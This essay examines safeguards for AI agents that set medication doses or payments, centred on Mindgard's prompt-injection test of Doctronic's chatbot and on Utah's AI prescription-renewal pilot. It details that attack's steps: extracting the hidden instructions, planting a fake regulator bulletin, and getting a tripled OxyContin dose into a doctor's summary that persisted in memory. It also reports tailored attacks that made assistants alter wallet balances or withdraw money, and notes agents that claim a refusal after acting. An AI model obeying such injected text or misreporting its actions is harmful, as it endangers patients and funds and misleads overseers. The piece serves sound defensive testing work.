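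This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case ratings.

An attack could be harder to flag than the errors in this trial. If the rating models read the same poisoned document as the main model, they might all rate a manipulated dose highly. A green light could then make a doctor less likely to question the dose.

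#### Time to refuse

Reviewers can't investigate a proposal if they don't have time for the work that refusing it creates. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double checks. A hospital could limit how many approvals one person handles in an hour. A company could wait a few hours between approving a payment and transferring it, so an employee has time to call the supplier.

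The software should make refusing as easy as approving and should never treat a lack of response as approval. If no one responds, a payment request can expire, but an urgent drug order has to go to another clinician.

### Delays and misplaced blame

Routine sign-off takes time away from other work. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If approving an AI proposal took as long, the reviewer in the example would spend about 36 hours checking proposals for each of the three altered ones caught. Patients can also suffer while an order waits. Utah has allowed some AI prescription renewals without a doctor's sign-off.

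Faulty AI drafts also add to the workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research based on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. The system also drafted answers to the 80% of messages that got no reply.

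Another objection is that a signature can shift blame to someone with little control over the system. ISMP notes that many practitioners see double checks mainly as a way to share responsibility, and that staff can become careless when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. If a manager gives a doctor ten seconds per order, investigators may blame the doctor for approving a bad dose and overlook the developer who built the agent and the manager who set the pace. Responsibility is a good argument for sign-off only when the reviewer has the information, time and authority to refuse.

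Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, opposes adding any more approval steps. According to ReversingLabs, he argues that an agent behaves differently each time it runs, so nobody can approve its behavior in advance. He would rather build systems that detect failures quickly, identify the cause and adapt.

His argument is stronger against approving an agent once and then trusting it than against approving a single action. When a pharmacist sees an order for 270 milligrams, the drug, dose and patient are already fixed, and software can ensure that nothing changes afterwards. Detecting the failure quickly may make it possible to recover a payment, but not a drug that the patient has already received.

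## Whether several checks together are enough

A hospital can combine a model that resists prompt attacks with fixed dose limits and human sign-off. An unsafe dose in the model's text then reaches a patient only if it falls within the limits and the person approving the order misses it. Some developers conclude that an error in the model's text matters little on its own. Critics reply that the later checks often rely on what the model wrote, so one successful attack can weaken several checks at once.

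Mindgard, a company that sells security tests for AI systems, got Doctronic's chatbot to recommend triple the usual starting dose of an opioid. Doctronic and the state of Utah, which lets the company's AI renew prescriptions, replied that the renewal system has safeguards against this.

### How a false dose got into a note for a doctor

Doctronic runs an online clinic in all 50 US states. Patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot and can then book a video visit with a doctor. Before the visit, the chatbot writes the doctor a summary that includes a proposed treatment.

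Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes tests of this public chatbot that began on 9 January 2026. The OxyContin attack had four steps:

1. The researchers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which showed that its medical knowledge ended in June 2024.
2. They gave it an invented bulletin from a regulator that doesn't exist. The bulletin set the standard starting dose of OxyContin for adults at 30 milligrams every 12 hours.
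3. Posing as a patient with chronic back pain, they asked only for the standard dose.
4. They asked to see a doctor, and the chatbot wrote a summary that recommended starting the patient on 30 milligrams every 12 hours.

Because the patient never asks for a high dose, the doctor would see the 30 milligrams as the AI's own recommendation. According to the chatbot's instructions, a doctor could be available 10 to 15 minutes after booking, which leaves little time to check the summary.

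The researchers stopped before any doctor could act on the note, and they requested no prescriptions. The test therefore shows that an attacker could put a false dose in front of a doctor, but not how many doctors would have prescribed it.

Mindgard also found that the false dose persisted after the conversation ended. Doctronic stored the summary and added it to the chatbot's instructions in the same user's later chats, where it looked like ordinary medical history. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told MedCity News that the manipulation happened in a single session and changed nothing for other users. Both accounts can be true, since the dose carried over only for the user who had planted it. But the false dose could also reach a doctor through one of those later chats, which would no longer contain the invented bulletin.

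Mindgard reported the problem on 23 January. Doctronic's support staff said they had passed it on, but the company closed the ticket twice, the second time after Mindgard objected that the flaw remained. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March.

### What Doctronic and Utah answer

Pavelle's main objection is that Mindgard tested the wrong system. He told MedCity News that the Utah system reads medications from the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It covers about 190 drugs and no controlled substances, so it cannot renew OxyContin at any dose. It also checks doses against external clinical databases and sends unusual cases to a doctor.

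According to Axios, Pavelle said that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programs, whatever appears in a conversation or a note. If so, even the doctors on the public service couldn't have prescribed the OxyContin. Mindgard responds that the same method would work with any medication, but its published account includes no test with an ordinary drug such as a blood pressure tablet.

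The rule that the AI may only renew prescriptions is Doctronic's strongest point, because it also protects patients who take drugs on the list. If injected text tripled the dose of a blood pressure drug, the new order would no longer match the existing prescription, and software could block it without using any medical knowledge.

It is harder to establish whether the Utah system works this way. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, acknowledged that his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot exists. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) describes the difference between the systems as reassuring but not conclusive.

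### Which dose rules would stop 30 milligrams

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. Its US prescribing information gives a starting dose of 10 milligrams every 12 hours for patients who aren't used to opioids, and warns that higher starting doses can fatally slow their breathing. Single doses above 40 milligrams and daily totals above 80 milligrams are only for patients who have developed a tolerance.

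Suppose a clinic that does prescribe OxyContin uses 40 and 80 milligrams as its general limits. The false dose of 30 milligrams twice a day comes to 60 milligrams, so it passes both. Other rules would give different results:

| Rule | 30 mg every 12 hours, patient new to opioids | 30 mg every 12 hours, patient who already takes that dose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 mg per dose and 80 mg per day | Pass | Pass |
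| At most 10 mg every 12 hours for patients new to opioids | Block | Pass, because the rule doesn't apply |
| Renewals only, at the existing dose | Block | Pass |
| No controlled substances | Block | Block |

The general maximum does not protect the patient in most danger. The starting-dose rule would stop the order, but applying it requires knowing whether the patient already takes opioids. Like a child's weight, that information should come from the record, not the chatbot. If the pharmacy record shows no earlier opioid prescriptions, the software should treat the patient as new to opioids.

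So the claim that "a dose limit" checked the model's output isn't very informative. A clinic could have a working limit, test it with an order for 300 milligrams, and still let this attack through.

### What Utah's agreement requires

Utah can suspend some of its rules to let companies test AI products under state supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more months.

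A patient who wants a renewal must prove their identity and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo. The system then queries Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over. Otherwise, the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health before deciding whether to renew.

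Doctors check fewer renewals as the pilot progresses:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts describe a longer first phase. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals, rather than only those for the first 250 patients.

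Only phase one includes human sign-off, but pharmacists remain a check in every phase. They can see that an AI issued the renewal and may refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point, but an attacker who wants the wrong dose has no reason to.

The agreement also weakens one argument for sign-off, that somebody has to answer for a bad decision. Every prescription needs a named prescriber, but Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline clinicians whose only role is to lend their name to the AI's renewals. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance for the AI, according to Becker's. But a state review in May found that the company's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for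 AI renewals.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending the pilot immediately. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects and other drugs, and that patients who don't get one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

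The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that the pilot was still in phase one, with a licensed doctor approving every renewal. That answers the board's concern about phase one but not about the later phases, when most renewals would go out unreviewed.

The board's objection also points to a weakness in the renewal rule, which protects against a changed number but repeats the last dose even if it is no longer right. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office notes that a pharmacy record lacks laboratory results. The record may also still list a drug as active after a hospital has stopped it or changed the dose. For example, a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may need less of the diabetes drug metformin than before. The AI could renew the old dose without any attack, and a comparison with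 the pharmacy record would not reveal the error.

The office decided against requiring access to a patient's full medical record. It preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share it and ask those who refuse why. One argument was that ordinary renewals are often based on limited information too, since busy clinics approve many requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Another was that patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. The office accepted, though, that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

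It also proposed extra checks for some drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for instance, Doctronic would have to ask about signs of bleeding and send any patient who answers yes to a doctor. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs.

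### What the pilot has shown so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

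In 1,000 such cases, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information about 65 of them. In phase three, when doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals, they would see only about three to seven of those 65, and only after the prescriptions had gone out. Most of the 65 may well be harmless. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

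The pilot has also grown slowly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data that the public radio station KUER published, reports 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If doctors have to approve 250 renewals in each class of medication, the pilot could have reached that number in at most two classes.

This may explain why doctors were still approving every renewal. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate refills soon, but in October the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve each one. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November, so the state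 has presumably extended the agreement.

Utah has approved similar pilots. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI's refill program will have outside evaluators and better access to health records, partly because of lessons from the Doctronic pilot. Another company, Nolla Health, now uses AI to write first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription has no earlier dose to match, so this pilot can't use the renewal rule and relies instead on a list of eight creams and gels that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

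### What nobody outside has tested

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the Utah renewal system against an attacker. Mindgard tested the public chatbot instead. The agreement rates come from doctors who work for Doctronic and measure how the AI handles ordinary requests. The state's conclusion that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to "typical users" doesn't cover someone who plants false instructions.

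It is therefore unclear whether text in a photo of a pill bottle, or in a patient's answers, could influence the AI's decision to renew. The external dose checks might use general maximums, which would have passed the 30 milligrams of OxyContin, or they might use rules for the individual patient. It is also unclear how often the reviewing doctors would notice a dose that an attacker had changed.

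The most important question is whether ordinary code or the model compares the requested dose with the pharmacy record. The agreement requires the comparison but doesn't specify that code must make it. If code takes the dose directly from the record, an attacker who controls the model's text can't change it. If the model reads both doses and reports whether they match, injected text could make it report a false match. Pavelle insists that the chatbot can't alter the code that governs prescriptions, which suggests the safer design, but his statement is the only evidence outsiders have.

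### The arithmetic of several checks

Suppose half of all attacks meant to change a dose make the model write an unsafe number. A range check lets 10% of those numbers through, and the reviewer misses 40% of those that get through. The share of attacks that reach a patient is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%. The model's own resistance, the range check and the reviewer together stop the other 98%, although none of them is very good alone.

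The 10% figure applies only if attackers don't aim for the limit. If they know the maximum, or find it by trial and error, they can choose a number that always passes. The result is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%, which is ten times as high as before. The limit still prevents the largest overdoses, but it no longer reduces the number of successful attacks.

The reviewer's rate can also be misleading. To multiply rates like this, each one has to apply to the cases that got through the previous check:

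P(harmful order) = P(unsafe number) × P(passes the limit, if unsafe) × P(reviewer misses it, if unsafe and within the limit)

Suppose researchers measured the 40% in a test where nine out of ten errors were large enough for the range check to block. If reviewers missed 35% of those large errors and 85% of the errors within the limit, they missed 40% overall (0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 85%). But in the working system, reviewers see only the errors within the limit, so they would miss 85% of the errors that reach them. Because the range check already blocks the large errors that reviewers are better at catching, human review adds less protection than the 40% figure suggests.

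| Assumptions | Unsafe number | Passes the limit | Reviewer misses it | Reaches the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each check works independently | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| Reviewer is worse at errors within the limit | 50% | 10% | 85% | 4.25% |
| Attacker chooses a number that passes | 50% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Both problems together | 50% | 100% | 85% | 42.5% |

These percentages are illustrations, and no study has measured all three in one system. They are also rates per attack rather than per patient. If one request in 1,000 contains an attack, a 2% success rate means one manipulated dose per 50,000 requests, and a 20% rate means one per 5,000. But an attacker who can try 50 times, with a 2% chance each time, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody notices the failed attempts.

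The renewal rule could be so valuable because of the same arithmetic. If code allows only the dose already on record, almost no changed dose passes that check, so the final rate is close to zero even if the attacker fully controls the model and the reviewer approves everything. One check like this is more useful than several that each miss some attacks.

### Why checks fail together

Mindgard's test shows how one attack can defeat two safeguards. The false bulletin first changed the model's recommendation. The model then wrote the summary the doctor would read before the visit, so the doctor would start from the manipulated dose. Automation bias makes this worse, because a professional-looking summary is easy to trust.

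The doctor has some protection because they also talk to the patient and know the usual dose of OxyContin, but the patient in this scenario may be the attacker. A reviewer who only approves renewals on a screen has even less information. According to TechTarget, the doctors in Utah judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI omits a symptom or records a false one, the doctor can review the case carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

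A second AI may not fix this. Doctronic has a "guardian" system that monitors conversations for risky behavior, and the agreement provides for another language model to review every interaction. These may catch some attacks, but like other AI checkers, they process the same text that altered the main model's output.

Checks can also fail together because each person assumes someone else has already verified the number. This happened in 2013, without any AI, at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where a 16-year-old boy received 38½ tablets of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, describes the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

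1. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms. The ordering system used doses per kilogram for patients under 40 kilograms, and his doctor ordered 5 milligrams of trimethoprim per kilogram, or 193 milligrams.
2. The tablets contained 160 milligrams, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to match.
3. The doctor typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. This made the dose 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets.
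4. The software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about an overdose. Both dismissed the warning, as they did with many others.
5. A robot in the pharmacy packed the tablets exactly as ordered.
6. The nurse thought the number was strange, but she scanned the barcode and the computer confirmed that the tablets matched the order. She gave them to the boy.

He had a seizure but survived.

Two of the hospital's five apparent checks, the robot and the barcode scanner, never tested whether the dose was safe. They compared the tablets with the order, so once the order was wrong, they helped deliver the wrong dose. The scan also did some harm by reassuring the only person who had become suspicious. The overdose warnings did test the dose, but they were soft limits. A hard limit of, say, four tablets per dose would have stopped the order at step 3.

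One disaster can't show how often such checks fail, and Wachter chose this case because so many of them failed at once. Hospitals catch many errors that nobody writes about. But the case does show that counting checks is a poor way to judge safety. A hospital should ask what numbers each check compares and where those numbers come from.

The wrong dose at UCSF was also absurdly large, and an attacker would probably choose a less conspicuous one. The 30 milligrams of OxyContin in Mindgard's test is a normal tablet strength, so a robot would have packed it without difficulty, the barcode would have matched, and a nurse would have seen one tablet in the cup.

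### What would settle the dispute

An outside tester would need access to a copy of the Utah system with invented patients. The tester should first write the model's output directly, as if an attacker controlled it, to see whether any changed dose can get past the software. If none can, Pavelle is right that an unsafe number in the chatbot's text matters little for renewals, and attacks on the model would mainly threaten its other decisions, such as whether to renew at all.

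If some changed doses do get through, the test should then measure how many the doctors catch. Some doctors should see the AI's summary, and others only the pharmacy record and the patient's own answers. If the doctors with the summary miss clearly more of the changed doses, Mindgard is right that manipulated text also weakens the human check. The summary is less dangerous than it looks if both groups do equally well.

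Doctronic could answer part of the question without any test by publishing which software sets the dose on a renewal and where it gets the number, but the answer would apply only to the current version. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget cites, warns that companies may make significant changes to an AI tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny. If a later version is allowed to adjust doses or start new treatments, the rule that a renewal must match the last prescription will no longer protect the patient, and the limits and the reviewers will have to catch the errors that rule now stops.

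## How to test the limits and the sign-off step

A hospital or company can test its controls without putting a patient or any money at risk. Suppose a hospital has a dosing assistant that orders paracetamol for children, with hard limits of 15 milligrams per kilogram for each dose and 60 milligrams per kilogram a day. Suppose also that a company has a payment agent with caps of 500 euros per payment and 2,000 euros in any 24 hours, a list of approved payees, and software that matches each invoice to an order.

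Teams that use AI to generate medication doses or payment amounts should first test the limits without the model, then run the whole system with and without injected text, and then measure how many errors the approvers catch. This order makes it easier to tell which part failed.

### A copy with invented patients and accounts

Testers need a copy of the working system with the same software, limit table and approval screen. They fill it with invented patients, suppliers and bank accounts. The patients need weights, laboratory results and existing medication orders, and the invoices need matching purchase orders and deliveries, because the checks use these records.

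The agent's passwords should work only in the copy. Tests can also go wrong. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that three US agencies have published voluntary guidance on agents that get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The guidance is for developers of the most advanced models, but its advice to watch for unexpected activity and confirm containment before an agent resumes work makes sense for hospitals as well.

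For every run, the testers save the tool call the agent attempted, the range check's result, the screen the approver saw, and the final value in the record or ledger. They judge the run by these rather than by the agent's reply, because an agent can write that it refused an order it has just placed.

Many testing tools check only the model's reply. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined PyRIT, a free Microsoft tool that sends attacks to a model, adapts them and scores the answers. PyRIT does not check by itself whether a tool call ran or whether a limit stopped it. A hospital could use it to deliver attacks, but would need its own script to read the record server afterwards.

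### Testing the limits without the model

Testers write tool calls themselves and send them straight to the range check, as if an attacker had complete control of the model. They try values just below, at and just above each limit, where programmers often make mistakes such as writing "less than" instead of "at most".

For an 18-kilogram child who isn't in severe pain, the limits come to 270 milligrams per dose and 1,080 per day.

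| Order | What it tests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 269 mg every 6 hours | Just below both limits | Pass |
| 270 mg every 6 hours | At both limits | Pass |
| 271 mg every 6 hours | Just above both limits | Block |
| 270 mg every 4 hours | Correct dose, too often | Block |
| 270 g every 6 hours | Larger unit | Block |
| 270 micrograms every 6 hours | Smaller unit | Block, which requires a minimum dose in the table |
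| 5.4 ml every 6 hours, from a liquid with 250 mg in 5 ml | Volume equal to 270 mg | Pass |
| 270 ml every 6 hours of the same liquid | Number kept, milligrams changed to milliliters | Block |
| "1.250" g | Ambiguous decimal mark | Block |
| 270 mg every 6 hours, no weight in the record | Missing weight | Block |
| 1,000 mg every 6 hours, with a weight of 67 kg in the tool call | False weight from the agent | Block |
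| A second order for 270 mg every 6 hours while the first is active | Split dose | Block |

The payment tests follow the same pattern.

| Payment request | What it tests | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 499.99 euros | Just below the cap | Pass |
| 500.00 euros | At the cap | Pass |
| 500.01 euros | Just above the cap | Block |
| 450 pounds, at a test rate of 1.15 euros to the pound | Changed currency, worth 517.50 euros | Block |
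| 400 with no currency | Missing currency | Block |
| "1.250" euros | Ambiguous decimal mark | Block |
| 0 euros or −400 euros | Impossible amounts | Block |
| Four payments of 490 euros at 23:55 and a fifth at 00:05 | Split payment across midnight | Block the fifth |
| Two simultaneous requests for 490 euros when the total is 1,470 | Running total | Pass one, block the other |
| 400 euros to a supplier's name with a different account number | Changed payee | Block |

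The negative amount matters because careless code might subtract it from the day's total and so make room for more spending.

Each test should isolate one rule. If the request for 500.01 euros has no matching order, the matching software will block it, and the testers won't notice if the cap is broken. So every test amount needs an order for exactly that sum, and the log has to record which rule blocked the payment.

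A value exactly at the limit can also cause a false block. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and in many programming languages three doses of 0.1 add up to slightly more than 0.3. Storing doses in whole micrograms and money in whole cents avoids this.

The testers should also test what happens when the limit table fails. They can disconnect it, make it respond a minute late, have it return nothing, or delete the entry for one drug. In every case, the system should block the order and alert a person. Ordinary software often carries on when one component fails to respond, which keeps a website running but here would let an order through unchecked. When the table is working again, the waiting orders must be checked again.

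Next, the testers log in with the agent's credentials and try to write an order directly to the record server, send a payment that bypasses the check, raise a limit, add a payee and change the child's weight. All five attempts should fail.

The range check is ordinary code and should give the same answer every time, so one wrong answer is a failed test, and repeating most tests adds little. Tests of simultaneous payments are an exception because their results depend on timing. They may pass 99 times and fail on the next run, so the testers should run them hundreds of times.

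### What US hospitals found with simulated orders

Hospitals in the United States have run a similar test since 2009, mostly for orders that doctors enter. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, includes it in a voluntary annual survey. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe how it works:

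1. The hospital downloads invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them in its own ordering system.
2. A clinician enters dangerous test orders for them. Almost all come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.
3. The clinician records whether the system warned, blocked the order or did nothing.
4. The hospital receives its score, which is the share of dangerous orders that triggered the correct response, along with separate scores for each type of error.

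Some of the orders are harmless controls, and a hospital that reports too many alerts on them is disqualified. Otherwise a system that warned about everything would get a perfect score. Hospitals have at most six hours to finish the test, though most need two or three. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to share answers.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2015, the systems missed 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones, according to MedCity News (2016). *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent scores average about 75%, although the test changed somewhat in 2020.

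Dose checks work better than most other medication safety checks. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports that systems in 112 hospitals caught about 88% of both excessive single doses and excessive daily doses, but only 52% of the orders that required checking a laboratory result. About one excessive single dose in eight still got no warning, even though comparing a dose with a maximum is the easiest of these checks.

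Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met its standard for ordering systems in 2025, up from 66% in 2018, but a hospital can meet that standard even if its software misses four in ten common, serious errors. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the standard requires doctors to enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through the system, and the system to warn about at least 60% of these errors. HealthExec's *Leapfrog* reports that an earlier standard required warnings about only 50%.

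Florida's attorney general has also sued Leapfrog, accusing it of passing off unvetted penalties as expert-backed hospital grades (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*).

Higher scores seem to go with less harm. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which every five-point rise in the score went with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. Co and colleagues describe the same relationship as a 43% reduction for every five points. That rate can't hold over a wide range, because a 25-point rise would then eliminate 94% of preventable injuries. The link may also exist partly because careful hospitals both score higher and have fewer injuries.

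For anyone buying an AI dosing assistant, the most useful finding is that the same product's performance can vary widely. Co and colleagues tested a commercial drug database with every warning switched on, and it scored 94%, while the hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% in 2018. For excessive single doses, the database scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 80.6%, with at least one hospital scoring zero.

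Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, and that company benefits if the hospitals' settings are blamed. But independent comparisons of hospitals' scores support the same conclusion. In one group of 16 hospitals with the same record software and drug database, scores ranged from 26% to 89%. A vendor's test result is therefore weak evidence about the limits in a particular hospital.

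Leapfrog's test gives credit for a warning that the doctor can dismiss, but an AI agent's order should count as caught only if the software blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The test also doesn't measure what the doctor does after a warning, so the hospital has to test the approvers separately.

### Paired runs with and without the injected text

Once the limits work, the testers test the whole system in pairs of runs. Both runs use the same patient, request, model version and settings, and differ only in one passage of a referral letter. That passage is injected text in one run and harmless text of about the same length in the other, such as directions to the clinic's parking lot. The second run includes harmless text because any added text can shift a model's answer a little. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also describes a method that isolates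 one variable, used on 14 models.

Before the runs, a pharmacist writes down the correct dose for each invented patient, and an accountant writes down the correct amount and account number for each invoice. The testers then compare each tool call with the matching answer.

Suppose the testers run 200 pairs with the dosing assistant and get these results:

| | Correct dose with the injected text | Wrong dose with the injected text |
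|---|---|---|
| Correct dose with the harmless text | 170 pairs | 24 pairs |
| Wrong dose with the harmless text | 4 pairs | 2 pairs |

The assistant ordered a wrong dose in 26 of the 200 attacked runs (13%) and in six of the runs without an attack (3%), so the injected text raised the rate by 10 percentage points.

Only the 28 pairs with one correct and one wrong dose are evidence about the effect of the text. If the text had no effect, the wrong dose in each of those pairs would be equally likely to come from either run. The attacked run would then have the wrong dose in at least 24 of the 28 pairs only about once in 11,000 experiments, so chance is a poor explanation.

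Most of the attacks should aim for values within the limits. For example, an attack could try to raise the 18-kilogram child's dose from 180 milligrams to 270. For the payment agent, an attack could raise the price in an order before the invoice arrives, so that the invoice matches it, or add to a lawyer's bill that has no order. Testers should also include some tenfold errors to confirm that the range check works as well in the full system as it did alone.

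The results should include the size and direction of each change. A change from 180 to 185 milligrams is harmless, but a change from 180 to 90 would leave a child in pain, and counting both only as "wrong dose" hides that difference.

In the first round, the testers replace the approver with a script that approves everything. This shows what the software stops by itself. It also collects wrong proposals that got past every limit, which the hospital can later show to real approvers.

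### Attacks written for the system

The results depend heavily on who writes the attacks. Standard collections of attacks are easy to run and repeat, but the collections contain nothing about a particular hospital's tools, and developers may have trained their models on them.

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) compares a standard collection of attacks with attacks written for one system. The security company tested a financial assistant it built for its research. The assistant could verify users, check balances, withdraw money and run database queries.

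On the standard collection, the assistant got a risk score of 11 out of 100 (low). None of the attempts to get harmful content worked, but about 20% of the prompt injections did. The company's other scan first asked the assistant about its tools, database and restrictions, then used the answers to write attacks. On that scan, the assistant's risk score was 71 (high).

In the most serious attack, a fictional scenario got the assistant to change balances in 88 wallets, worth $440,000 in total. The attack worked on the fifth attempt. The company checked the logs to confirm that the assistant had changed the balances and hadn't merely claimed to.

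The amount comes to $5,000 per wallet, so a cap of $10,000 per transaction would have allowed every change, but a cap on the total could have stopped most of them. The assistant also seems to have changed the wallets through its database tool. If so, a limit on the withdrawal tool would not have applied to the changes. Testers should therefore look for another way around each limit.

Palo Alto Networks repeated the exercise in *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026). After the attack presented a withdrawal as a test, an assistant withdrew $900 without asking for authorization again. The company treats the transaction number in the assistant's reply as proof that the money moved, but a model can invent such a number, so the server's log is better evidence.

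Palo Alto Networks sells the product that ran these scans, uses its own scale for the risk scores, and doesn't report how many attempts each scan made. The second scan also kept adapting its attacks, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 11 and 71 came from knowing the system and how much from persistence. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts and judge both by the logs. The main point is still convincing, because a collection of attacks written without knowledge of a withdrawal tool can hardly test that tool's limits.

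Hijacking tests that the US government published in January 2025 provide independent evidence for tailored attacks. CAISI, a center within NIST, was then called the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its *Technical Blog* describes the tests, which used the AgentDojo benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024.

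The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a random selection of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other settings they weren't written for, including banking.

The 81% figure is a poor guide to current models, which resist attacks far better, but the method is still useful. A hospital can write attacks against half of its invented patients and test them on the other half, which shows whether an attack works generally or only on the cases it was written for.

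*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. But every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

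CAISI also found that attacks which worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A hospital that runs a small open model should therefore also test it with attacks that succeeded against stronger models.

The competition has continued, with rounds up to August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists unintended financial transactions among its scenarios. In January 2026, the US government asked the public for information on securing AI agents, citing the hijacking research in its Federal Register notice (2026).

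### How many trials are enough

Suppose the testers run 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the result makes rates well above 1% unlikely, but a rate of about 1% remains possible. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after *n* independent trials without a success is 3/*n*.

Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends on how many times an attacker can try. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

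| Trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

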